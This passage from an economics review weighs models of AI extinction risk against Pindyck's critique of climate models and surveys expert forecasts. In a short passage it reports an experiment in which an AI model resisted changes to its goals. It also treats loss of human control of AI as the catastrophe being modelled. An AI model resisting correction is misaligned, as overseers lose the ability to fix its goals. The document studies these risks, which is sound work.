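| Assumptions | Average share of GDP | Runs in which the best share is zero | Runs in which it is at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges above | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Concern for one future generation | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
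| Initial risk of 0–10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

Jones chose all the ranges. He considers 0 to 2 percent a fairly conservative range for the risk, since AI researchers in one survey gave median estimates of 5 or 10 percent. He cites no comparable evidence for how much a dollar of spending reduces the risk, although spending nothing is optimal in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

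In slides from August 2025, Jones concluded that it was straightforward to justify spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion, which is much less than the simulation's average. This is a policy figure, unlike anything in *The A.I. Dilemma*, and because it is low, it is somewhat less vulnerable to errors in the inputs. It would still be too high if the true risk were very small or if nobody knew how to spend the money well.

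### A tolerable risk of 0.28 percent

Jakub Growiec of the SGH Warsaw School of Economics and Klaus Prettner of the Vienna University of Economics and Business reached a more cautious conclusion than Jones. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide the path to catastrophe into steps. AI that can do all economically valuable work arrives with probability p₁. It takes over society's main decisions with probability p₂. Its goals then conflict with human welfare with probability p₃. If they don't, there is still a probability p₄ that humans cannot correct the AI when its goals later turn out to be wrong. The probability of catastrophe is

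p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50 percent, the result is 19 percent. Growiec and Prettner also choose sets of probabilities that roughly reproduce the public estimates of well-known AI researchers and executives, which range from less than 0.01 percent to more than 95 percent. They stress that the four separate probabilities are only illustrations and decline to say which total is right.

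They ask instead how much risk a planner should tolerate. Their baseline has an η of 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent a year if AI takes over, compared with 1.75 percent if it doesn't. If misaligned AI would kill everyone immediately, the break-even risk is 0.28 percent. If AI were certain to cause extinction at a known date, the planner would accept AI only if that date were at least 196 years away. If the yearly hazard kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would never accept AI.

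The 0.28 percent depends heavily on how much Growiec and Prettner assume life is worth. Their utility function is

u(C) = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

which equals zero when C is 1. They describe this as a subsistence minimum, below which a person dies. Their published results fit a present-day C of about 47,000, which looks like yearly consumption in dollars and would put the minimum at about a dollar a year. With an η of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of average consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model.

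If a year of life were worth 6 years of consumption and the rest of the baseline stayed the same, the break-even risk would be about 16 percent, so risk aversion alone doesn't explain why the model's planner is so cautious. The constant that sets how much better living is than dying matters at least as much, and US safety rules imply a value for it much closer to Jones's.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people would pay for safety, this time with logarithmic utility. To avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever. This is less extreme than it sounds, because consumption would grow by 30 percent a year and return to its old level in seven years. With a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a 1 percent chance that an initially safe AI causes extinction 50 years later, people would still give up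 at least 10 percent of their consumption for every growth rate and discount rate in the table.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that governments and companies should immediately spend much more on AI safety, but they don't recommend an amount. Their argument for more spending is stronger than their figure for tolerable risk. Jones also finds that substantial spending is usually justified, despite putting a far lower value on life.

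### Learning before adopting

In Jones's simple model, society chooses once and never learns anything new. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study the case where society can learn more about a technology's harms before using it everywhere. An invented example shows why the chance to learn can favor delay. Suppose a technology is worth 5 a year for two years if it is safe, but there is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous. Adopting a dangerous technology brings no benefit and does permanent harm worth 60.

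Adopting the technology now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60, or 3, so a planner who had to decide today would go ahead. But if a year of study would reveal whether it is dangerous, waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 5, or 4.5. The planner would give up a year of benefits but avoid the harm. If people could easily undo the harm, the planner would have less reason to wait.

Acemoglu and Lensman's main result is qualitative. As *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarizes it, society may do best to adopt a transformative technology gradually when the harms are uncertain and adopters don't bear all of them. Companies that ignore the harm to others would move too fast. The result doesn't require an estimate of extinction risk, but it does assume people can learn about the danger before it is too late.

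*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) describes a related model that Koh and Sanguanmoo published the same year. They assume that a regulator doesn't know how society will learn about a technology's dangers, and find that a speed limit that adapts over time gives the best worst-case guarantee. Their result is also a rule for policy, not an estimate of the risk.

### When faster growth lowers the risk

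Jones also assumes that a society without AI is perfectly safe. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner drop this assumption. If dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons already exist, stopping progress leaves people exposed to them indefinitely.

Suppose civilization has to pass through a stage of technology in which the yearly hazard of catastrophe is 0.5 percent. If the stage lasts 100 years, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 percent. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the probability falls to 22 percent. A society that stops in the middle of the stage faces the hazard every year until a catastrophe happens.

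Wealth can lower the risk as well. In Jones's model, a year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer. For a similar reason, a richer society is willing to sacrifice more consumption for safety, so the yearly risk may first rise with growth and then fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that economists have used to describe pollution. Growiec and Prettner give the equation behind it as

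h = k × C^ε × x^β

where C is consumption, x is the share of output that society doesn't set aside for safety, and k, ε and β are positive constants. As C grows, humanity can survive in the long run only if x falls toward zero fast enough. The hopeful result therefore depends on future governments devoting almost all of a very large output to safety.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may well be high. Up to that rate, society doesn't have to choose between consumption and survival. This is a qualitative result about growth in general and doesn't establish that faster AI development is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note in the December 2024 version that acceleration can increase total risk if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration is itself dangerous.

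The second exception may well apply to AI. If the danger comes from building each new system for the first time, faster progress fits the same dangerous steps into fewer years without reducing the total risk. Growiec and Prettner also doubt that AI could make up for its own risk by removing others. They argue that humanity could expect to last at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural dangers, and perhaps a tenth or a hundredth of that with nuclear and biological weapons. They think AI without guaranteed safety would probably reduce this to decades. Their conclusion depends on that last estimate, which is a judgment.

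### A 2026 model of pacing AI

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how a company divides its computing power between serving customers, developing stronger AI and researching safety, which is a narrower choice than whether to build AI at all. A regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling, but can't delay development so long that a foreign rival catches up. Catastrophe in this model means that humans irreversibly lose control of AI, which would not necessarily kill everyone.

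The probabilities come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one of its worked examples, the group gives a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if companies go at full speed from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. It expects the transition to take 18 months at that pace. Gan also uses the group's judgments to estimate how much protection safety research provides, and acknowledges that these inputs are judgments rather than measurements.

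At the end of that period, without any safety research, the monthly hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling. Safety researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. If the company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, because the rival allows a delay of about a year. It therefore cannot keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 percent (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes. Even if research is more productive than that, the company may fail to keep both, because it also has to develop the AI.

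Gan proposes that the company spend the first year entirely on safety and then follow its original development schedule a year late. Computing power doubles every six months, so after a year the company has four times as much. It can repeat its original research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, which leaves more for safety. This plan works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. At exactly that level, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent. Customers get nothing for 30 months, until development is complete, and lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years.

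Gan does not put a dollar value on catastrophe or combine the 8 percent and the 13 percent into a single measure, so the model has no break-even risk. A regulator can use the model to check whether a risk ceiling and a deadline are compatible, given some belief about safety research.

If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, a company that obeys the ceiling has to slow down so much that it spends far longer exposed to a lower monthly risk. Whether the ceiling then does harm or good depends on how the modeler sets the hazards. When Gan adjusts them so that full-speed development still carries a 75 percent risk, the ceiling raises the probability of catastrophe by 6.6 percentage points. When Gan leaves them unchanged, full-speed development carries a 93.5 percent risk, and the ceiling lowers it to 88.1 percent.

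## Which of Pindyck's charges apply to the AI models

Pindyck criticized models that contain a temperature, a damage function and a price per ton of carbon. The growth-versus-extinction models contain none of these, but each weakness he found has a counterpart in them.

| Pindyck's target in climate models | Closest counterpart in the AI models |
|---|---|
| Probability of extreme warming | Extinction hazard (h) |
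| Damage function | Value of a year of life (v), curvature of utility (η), treatment of unborn people |
| Discount rate | The same rate, in models where time passes |
| Monte Carlo simulation | Jones's simulation of safety spending |
| Extrapolation from mild warming to 5 °C | Inference from today's AI systems to extinction |

### The extinction hazard

The charge about tail probabilities applies fully to Jones's simple model. With logarithmic utility, growth of 10 percent and a v of 6, it is best to run the AI for 1/h − 60 years. The table varies h and holds everything else fixed. The last two columns repeat the calculation for an η of 2.

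| Yearly hazard (h) | Years of AI, η = 1 | Total extinction risk | Years of AI, η = 2 | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 940 | 61% | 26.7 | 2.6% |
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11.0 | 5.3% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 1.25% | 20 | 22% | 2.5 | 3.1% |
| 1.67% or more | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

In Jones's model, halving the hazard from 1 to 0.5 percent adds a century to the time society should use AI, while raising it to 1.67 percent means society should not use AI at all. This cutoff is g/v, so it is the same for every η. Jones compared only hazards of 1 and 2 percent, and remarked that our uncertainty surely includes both. No measurement could distinguish a hazard of 1 percent from one of 1.67 percent, yet the model's recommendation on whether to use AI depends on that difference.

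In climate models, the chance of very large losses is one input among several. Even when Pindyck's imaginary expert ruled out such losses, the expert's estimates implied a carbon price of $55 a ton. But if the extinction risk h is zero in Jones's simple model, society should run the AI forever, so there is no dilemma to study.

In the columns for an η of 2, the planner never accepts a total risk above about 5.4 percent, whatever the hazard h. A lower hazard makes each year of AI safer, but people soon become so rich that they have little to gain from another year. A society that knew nothing about h could therefore still learn roughly how much total risk to tolerate. But it would need to know h to tell when it had reached that limit.

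Breaking the probability into steps doesn't supply the missing evidence. Growiec and Prettner multiply four probabilities to get the chance of catastrophe, and three different sets of numbers in their table give totals between 15 and 20 percent. In one, every step is a coin toss. In another, transformative AI is certain to arrive but has only a 30 percent chance of taking over. In the third, it probably takes over but is very likely to be friendly. They know of no survey of experts that covers the four probabilities separately, and they say there is no historical precedent or close analogy.

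Gan's results look less exposed because Gan lowers the risk ceiling in proportion to the assumed risk of catastrophe. The scenario assumes a 75 percent risk at full speed, and safety research needs at least 57 percent of the productivity Gan assumes to have any chance of meeting both the ceiling and the deadline. That minimum stays the same when Gan tries risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent. If the ceiling stayed fixed, a full-speed risk of 25 percent would reduce the minimum to about 35 percent.

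### What takes the place of the damage function

Models of AI extinction don't need the equation Pindyck attacked most harshly, the curve that converts a cause into a percentage loss, because extinction is a total loss. Someone still has to judge how bad that loss is compared with the gains from growth, and the answer depends on v and η.

The evidence for v is better than the evidence for damage at 5 °C. Economists can observe how much people pay to avoid small risks of death, and US agencies routinely use the results. But the range is still wide. In the paper on safety spending, Jones varies the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. In the simple model, with logarithmic utility and a hazard of 1 percent, the lower value justifies about 69 years of AI, with a total extinction risk of 50 percent, and the higher value justifies about 6 years, with a total risk of 6 percent.

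These values also come from choices about small risks to one person, where everyone else survives. Applying them to a one-in-three chance that everyone dies is an extrapolation, much like applying a damage function to 6 °C of warming.

Economists also have data on η, from how people save and invest. The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) puts the measured value at around 1.5. With that value, Jones's simple model gives 8 years of AI and a total risk of 8 percent, much closer to the results for an η of 2 than to those for an η of 1. The data come from people with roughly today's incomes, and nobody has observed how much people enjoy consumption 55 times higher. But if η is well above 1, as most of the evidence suggests, the model no longer gives the results with the highest risk.

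How much unborn people should count also matters, and no data can settle it. harsimony started from the case in which AI brings limitless consumption and doubles the human lifespan, where Jones's planner accepts a 30 percent risk of extinction, then let AI raise population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year and tried three ways of valuing the extra people.

| How the planner values population | Acceptable extinction risk |
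|---|---|
| Jones's original version | 30% |
| Every extra person counts fully | 52% |
| Each doubling of the population adds the same value | 36% |
| The value of extra people falls faster still | 8% |

Concern for future people can justify taking a risk on AI, because the planner expects a successful AI to increase their number. harsimony notes that if every extra person counts fully, fast enough population growth would justify almost any risk.

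Models where the hazard changes as technology advances also contain a form of damage function. Gan needs a curve that links an AI system's capability to its danger. In the scenario, danger per unit of capability grows exponentially, and three-quarters of the danger falls in the upper half of the capability range. The leading company crosses that half in the last three months. Gan chose this shape for the curve, and neither theory nor data supports it over others.

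If the danger were instead spread evenly over the range and still added up to 75 percent, the final system's hazard without safety research would be about 23 times the ceiling instead of 57 times. Safety research would then need about 44 percent of its assumed productivity instead of 57 percent. Pindyck exposed the same weakness in DICE when he replaced the square in its damage function with a cube.

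### Where discounting enters

Pindyck argued that once someone picks the discount rate, the climate model hardly matters. But in Jones's simple model, the discount rate cancels out because all the growth and all the risk arrive at once.

In Jones's second model, growth takes time, and the effective discount rate r (the rate of time preference, minus the birth rate, plus the death rate) no longer cancels out. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking when η is 2 and AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent. The rates in the first column apply to a world without AI.

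| Effective discount rate (r) | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5% | 52% |
| 2% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 4% | 5.7% | 18% |
| 6% | 5.7% | 14% |

If AI brings only growth, the discount rate has a small effect. The acceptable risk stays between 3.5 and 5.7 percent, while in the EPA's climate estimates changing the rate by one percentage point roughly tripled the social cost of carbon. If AI also lengthens lives, the rate matters much more and works in the opposite direction, because most of the extra years of life lie far in the future.

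The two problems differ mainly in timing. Most of the benefit of cutting emissions comes decades later, but in the AI models the danger and the first gains both come soon. In Jones's paper on spending, the risk arrives after ten years, so discounting at 1 percent a year lowers the value of avoiding it by about 10 percent, and even a 5 percent rate would lower it by only 40 percent.

A short horizon doesn't remove the issue entirely. Under Gan's plan, customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, but all of the value over the first two years.

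The hazard can also act as a discount rate itself. Growiec and Prettner weight the welfare of each future year by the chance that humanity is still alive to enjoy it. With a constant yearly hazard h, the weight on year t is

e^(−ρt) × e^(−ht) = e^(−(ρ + h)t)

A hazard of 1 percent therefore reduces the weight on the future as much as adding 1 percentage point to ρ does. A modeler who settles the ethics of discounting still needs to know h to determine how much weight later years should get.

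Pindyck's charge about discounting is therefore much weaker against the AI models than against climate-economy models. It becomes stronger when longer lives or future generations make up most of what is at stake.

### Simulation with assumed ranges

In 65 percent of the runs in Jones's simulation of safety spending, the best policy was to spend at least 1 percent of GDP. Pindyck's objection applies directly, because nobody knows the right distributions for the inputs. The 65 percent is a share of the input combinations Jones chose to include, and doesn't measure how likely the spending is to be worthwhile.

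This objection would largely not apply to a conclusion that held in every run, because the conclusion would be true whichever values in the ranges were correct, regardless of their distribution. It does apply to a conclusion that holds in most runs, because someone has to decide how much weight the other runs deserve. The runs in which Jones's planner spends nothing mostly combine a low risk with ineffective spending, which is roughly what skeptics of AI risk believe.

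Jones's range for the effect of safety spending starts at zero, so it also leaves out the possibility that spending does harm. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Jones's paper, points out that people who work on AI risk often accuse one another of making it worse.

Pindyck also complained that random draws cannot correct a wrong equation, and Jones's paper seems to contain one. In the baseline of the March 2025 version, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, about 1.6 years of GDP. This lowers the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones values the rest of an average life at 180 years of consumption, so the reduction is worth 0.33 percent of 180, or about 0.6 years of consumption. Output and consumption are the same in the model, so the supposedly best policy costs more than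 twice what it is worth on Jones's own figures.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones's equation counts only one year of the consumption that people give up over ten years, which understates the cost of safety by a factor of ten. For the same reason, Jones's test for whether any spending is worthwhile should not include the number of years until the risk arrives. Without that factor, the product in the baseline falls from 3 to 0.3, and spending is worthwhile only if it is above about 1.

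With this correction, spending nothing is the best policy in the baseline and in roughly five out of six random draws, compared with one in three draws in Jones's results. Jones's slides from August 2025 repeat the original figures. The problem did not show up in ten million draws because every draw used the same equation.

The case for spending still holds, but it depends much more on the size of the risk. If the initial risk is 5 percent, one of the median answers in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the corrected baseline implies spending about 8 percent of GDP a year. If the risk is 1 percent but people value one future generation the way Jones suggests, the figure is about 3 percent. Jones's closing proposal to spend a third of 1 percent of GDP would pay for itself over ten years if it lowered the risk by about 0.03 percentage points.

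In *Existential AI risk*, a discussion of Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) says the paper's core message "seems incontrovertible" given experts' forecasts about extinction and the timing of transformative AI. That may be right, but then those forecasts support the conclusion and the simulation adds little.

### Whether today's AI can calibrate the hazard

Economists cannot use weather records to estimate what 5 °C of warming would cost, but AI researchers have plenty of data on present systems and could try to use it to estimate h. Tests already measure capability in detail. Jones reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.7 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions in December 2024, compared with about 70 percent for doctoral students in the relevant field. Researchers can also count how often a system deceives its users or ignores an instruction.

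An invented example shows why such counts don't determine the hazard. Suppose AI systems carry out a billion important tasks a year and misbehave in one out of every thousand, which makes a million incidents. The yearly hazard is then

h = 1,000,000 × q

where q is the chance that a single incident leads to human extinction. If q is one in 100 million, h is 1 percent, and Jones's planner with logarithmic utility would run the AI for 40 years. If q is twice as large, h is 2 percent and the planner would not run it at all. Better testing could pin down the misbehavior rate almost exactly without providing any information about q.

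Climate economists can measure the dollars lost at 1 °C of warming and extrapolate to larger losses of the same kind. Economists modeling AI extinction risk can't do this, because there are no smaller extinctions to measure and the recorded AI incidents involve systems that people could still correct or switch off, unlike the system in the feared catastrophe.

A long record of safety would not help much either. If the hazard were constant, humanity would have to survive about 300 years of advanced AI before it could be 95 percent confident that the yearly hazard was below 1 percent. But the hazard may not be constant. In Gan's scenario, it rises from 0.5 percent a month to a rate about 250 times as high 18 months later. The chance of a catastrophe is 75 percent over the 18 months, but only about 15 percent in the first twelve. Someone who initially thought Gan's scenario and perfect safety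 equally likely would still give the scenario a 46 percent chance after a year without a catastrophe.

Experiments can provide evidence about particular steps toward a catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner argue that an AI system will tend to resist changes to its goals, and cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues that observed such behavior in Anthropic's model Claude. The experiment is evidence that the behavior is possible, but it doesn't provide a probability that a much more capable system would succeed in resisting.

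Forecasts have a related problem. Users of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at about 5 percent, with roughly 3 percentage points of that from AI. Growiec and Prettner repeat a warning that such forecasts are probably too optimistic, because after an extinction no one would be left to penalize the forecasters who predicted survival.

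Pindyck's complaint about extrapolation therefore applies more strongly to AI than to climate. Nobody has measured Gan's central unknown either, which is how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that today's models have made such research far more productive. Gan calls this a reason for optimism but not a number a regulator could use.

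### Where the precedent is weaker

Pindyck's complaint about black boxes hardly applies to Jones's models. Anyone can check the simple model by hand, and a few lines of arithmetic reveal the problem with the spending model. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, praised Jones's "simple and transparent analysis" and urged economists not to abandon important problems for lack of data. Pindyck wanted much the same from a climate model, and described his own alternative as "exceedingly simple and straightforward". He also accepted that economists can use a model to tell a coherent story even when they can't get the numbers from it, and Jones claims little more than that in his first paper.

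Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is the main exception. It has three linked modules and two optional extensions, and users can change many of the inputs, including how much computing power full automation would require.

With that much freedom, GATE is open to Pindyck's objection that a modeler can get almost any result. Epoch AI lets anyone experiment with the model online and lists what it leaves out, including the supply of training data and productivity growth from sources other than AI. But users who can change an input still may not know its correct value. GATE contains no extinction risk, so the objection applies to its growth forecasts.

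The charge of dishonesty is also hard to sustain against economists who say that their probabilities are invented or rest on judgment. Most of them report thresholds or conditions instead of a single best policy. But their conclusions are sometimes stronger than their inputs justify. Growiec and Prettner describe "an alarming underinvestment" in AI safety and call their results robust to a wide variety of parameter choices, even though their figure for tolerable risk depends heavily on the value they assume for a year of life.

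No government agency appears to have based a rule on any of the AI models. Agencies did use the social cost of carbon, and critics had reason to attack it because a wrong number could change what power plants and carmakers had to do. Its defenders' best argument also depended on official use, since they said courts would not let an agency count the harm from emissions as zero. Neither argument applies much to the AI models as long as they remain in academic papers.

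Unlike IAMs, the AI models also have no part that rests on mature science. Physics supports estimates of climate sensitivity, so an IAM lacks support only from the point where it converts warming into economic loss. No comparably mature science connects an AI system's capability to human extinction.

The hazard also depends on what people do, unlike the warming from a doubling of CO2. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that compete to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental work. Below a critical market size, the companies expect to gain from building it. Above that size, they race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Giving each company more resources always brings the technology sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on whether the market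 is above or below the critical size.

If that is right, h depends partly on policy. Jones's question of how much AI to use at a given hazard then leaves out some of the most important choices, such as how many companies compete and what rules they face. The dependence on policy also makes h even harder to estimate from past data, because changing the rules would change h. But governments may be able to lower h without first estimating it, which they can't do with climate sensitivity.

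### Published arguments from climate to AI

No published work appears to apply Pindyck's critique by name to models of AI and extinction. Jones cites only two of Pindyck's papers, both written with Ian Martin on the value of averting catastrophes, one of which also deals with lost lives. Jones treats them as part of the same line of research, not as a warning about it. Gan likewise borrows from environmental economics without discussing its critics. Gan uses an idea from models of environmental catastrophe, that a hazard can depend on a stock society is able to build up, and also draws on Weitzman's 1974 work on whether a regulator should fix a price or a quantity when costs are uncertain.

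Tyler Cowen used climate models as a favorable precedent when he called for models of AI risk. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* quotes him as saying that people worried about Covid-19 or climate change can point to many models, which others can examine and test against data, though nobody has to like them. Pindyck's work suggests the reply that the damage functions have never been tested this way at high temperatures, where a test would matter most. The newer AI models also lack data that could test them.

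harsimony asks directly what good a model is if it depends on facts about the future that nobody can know. The answer given is that models make it possible to compare approaches, discard those that are too sensitive to their inputs and identify the most important uncertainties. Defenders of IAMs say the same, and Pindyck largely accepts it for models used as teaching devices.

The most explicit comparison comes from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a US think tank that campaigns against regulation. Its *AI Economics Must Avoid The Ethical Mistakes Of Climate Economics* criticizes Acemoglu and Lensman's paper on adopting risky technologies gradually for using the Ramsey growth framework, which also underlies the social cost of carbon and which CEI considers scientifically shaky. It also warns that academic research can become a tool for a policy agenda chosen in advance.

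That warning resembles Pindyck's worry about modelers who pick a discount rate to get the answer they want. But CEI's main objection is to adding up welfare in this way, even if the numbers that go into the calculation were known. Better data therefore wouldn't answer it, though it would answer Pindyck's complaint that nobody knows those numbers. CEI's objection could also apply to most of Jones's work, which relies on a planner who adds up everyone's welfare. It does little to weaken Acemoglu and Lensman's central point, because the value of learning about a danger before accepting it doesn't depend on one particular way of adding up welfare.

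## Deciding about AI without a measured extinction probability

Pindyck responded to the lack of evidence about climate catastrophe by asking several hundred experts what they expected. Researchers have asked thousands of people similar questions about AI. The answers could replace the extinction hazard that Jones assumed, provided the respondents know something about the risk.

### Surveys of AI researchers

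AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the best-known survey in October 2023. It tried to reach everyone who had published the year before in any of six leading AI conferences and journals (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). It contacted 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent.

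Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | Replies | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

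The second version received higher estimates than the first in both 2022 and 2023. It should have received lower ones, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which advances in AI could end humanity. Mentioning a specific cause may have made a disaster easier to picture.

The means are two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Both may be too high for Jones's models, in which everyone dies, because they include the risk of permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that nobody knows how much of the reported risk is literal extinction. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

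### The 2022 tournament and its scores

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a US group that studies prediction, tried a more demanding method called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The participants spent months making predictions and trying to persuade one another.

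The AI experts and the superforecasters disagreed widely about the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, report the figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). The median expert put the chance at 3 percent, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, and only a quarter of the superforecasters went above 1 percent.

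By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts had given them 24.6 percent. Both groups were especially surprised when AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent.

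These results don't clearly favor the more worried group, because the experts were further off than the superforecasters on climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of CO2 from the air in 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts in both fields expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which turned out to be right for AI and wrong for carbon capture. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends.

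The institute also found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and how much long-run danger they saw, so a government cannot yet use the accuracy scores to justify preferring 3 percent to 0.38 percent.

AI researchers' forecasts of progress have shifted quickly. Grace and colleagues report that in 2022 researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, and a year later moved that date to 2047. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that a different group's median forecasts for AI research tests in 2025 were mostly close. Three-quarters of that group also saw more than a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their accuracy shows that they understood how fast AI was improving, but forecasting extinction requires more than that.

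### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the institute began surveying a standing panel of experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy about once a month. The panel had 339 members by November. In the first three rounds, members spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* contains the panel's newest figures on catastrophe, from May and June 2026. Experts estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. They gave one estimate for a world where AI remains a capable assistant in 2030 and another for a world where it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work.

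| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

An economist can't put the 10 percent directly into Jones's model, because the model is about extinction and a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of survivors. But the panel's separate estimates for slow and rapid progress are useful, because Jones's planner chooses between roughly those two worlds. If the panel is right, that choice changes the risk by a factor of about five.

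A second study from 2026 gives more alarming figures for much milder events. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least 10 percent likely to end in catastrophe within five years. Catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026). The financial threshold is not far beyond present experience, since Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. A headline could report either study as finding a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe.

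### How the AI surveys compare with Pindyck's

Pindyck's respondents gave estimates of the most likely loss from climate change that ranged from 2 to 30 percent of GDP. The tournament's AI experts disagreed even more about the risk of extinction from AI, with the 75th-percentile estimate 48 times the 25th-percentile estimate.

AI Impacts probably selected respondents better than Pindyck did. Its invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, so people worried about extinction had no special reason to reply. Respondents who had given little thought to the effects of superhuman AI also gave a median of 5 percent. By contrast, people who attended a debate on AI risk at Harvard University gave an average of 50.5 percent on a similar question (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

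Even a representative sample of AI researchers may be the wrong group to ask. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people often enter the field because they believe AI will change the world, and that this belief also makes disaster seem more plausible to them. Their argument suggests that researchers' estimates are too high. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, which suggests that they have not studied the question.

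Pindyck asked everyone the same questions, so nobody knows how much his wording affected the answers. Wording can greatly affect estimates of AI extinction risk. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who answered in percentages gave a median of 5 percent for extinction by 2100. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), others who saw examples of unlikely events and then answered in the form "1 in X" gave answers about 750,000 times lower, which would be around 1 in 15 million.

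Grace doubts that AI researchers who say 5 percent mean a number as tiny as 0.0001 percent. Someone who believed that would more naturally type 0 or 1, and people who have thought hard about the subject don't give lower answers. AI Impacts notes that one of the examples was the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, which may have lowered answers. But if a few examples can lower answers, many respondents had no firm estimate to report.

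The forecasts of Pindyck's respondents will be hard to score even in 2066, but if a forecast of extinction proves correct, nobody will be left to score it. The tournament's organizers partly got around this by rewarding people for predicting other participants' forecasts. That method has worked for questions about Covid-19 policy, but it can reward everyone for repeating a familiar number. The panel's forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to check. In 2026 its median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050.

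### An attempt to settle the disagreement

If experts disagree because they have seen different evidence, discussion should bring them closer. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side in the tournament changed the other's views much in four months.

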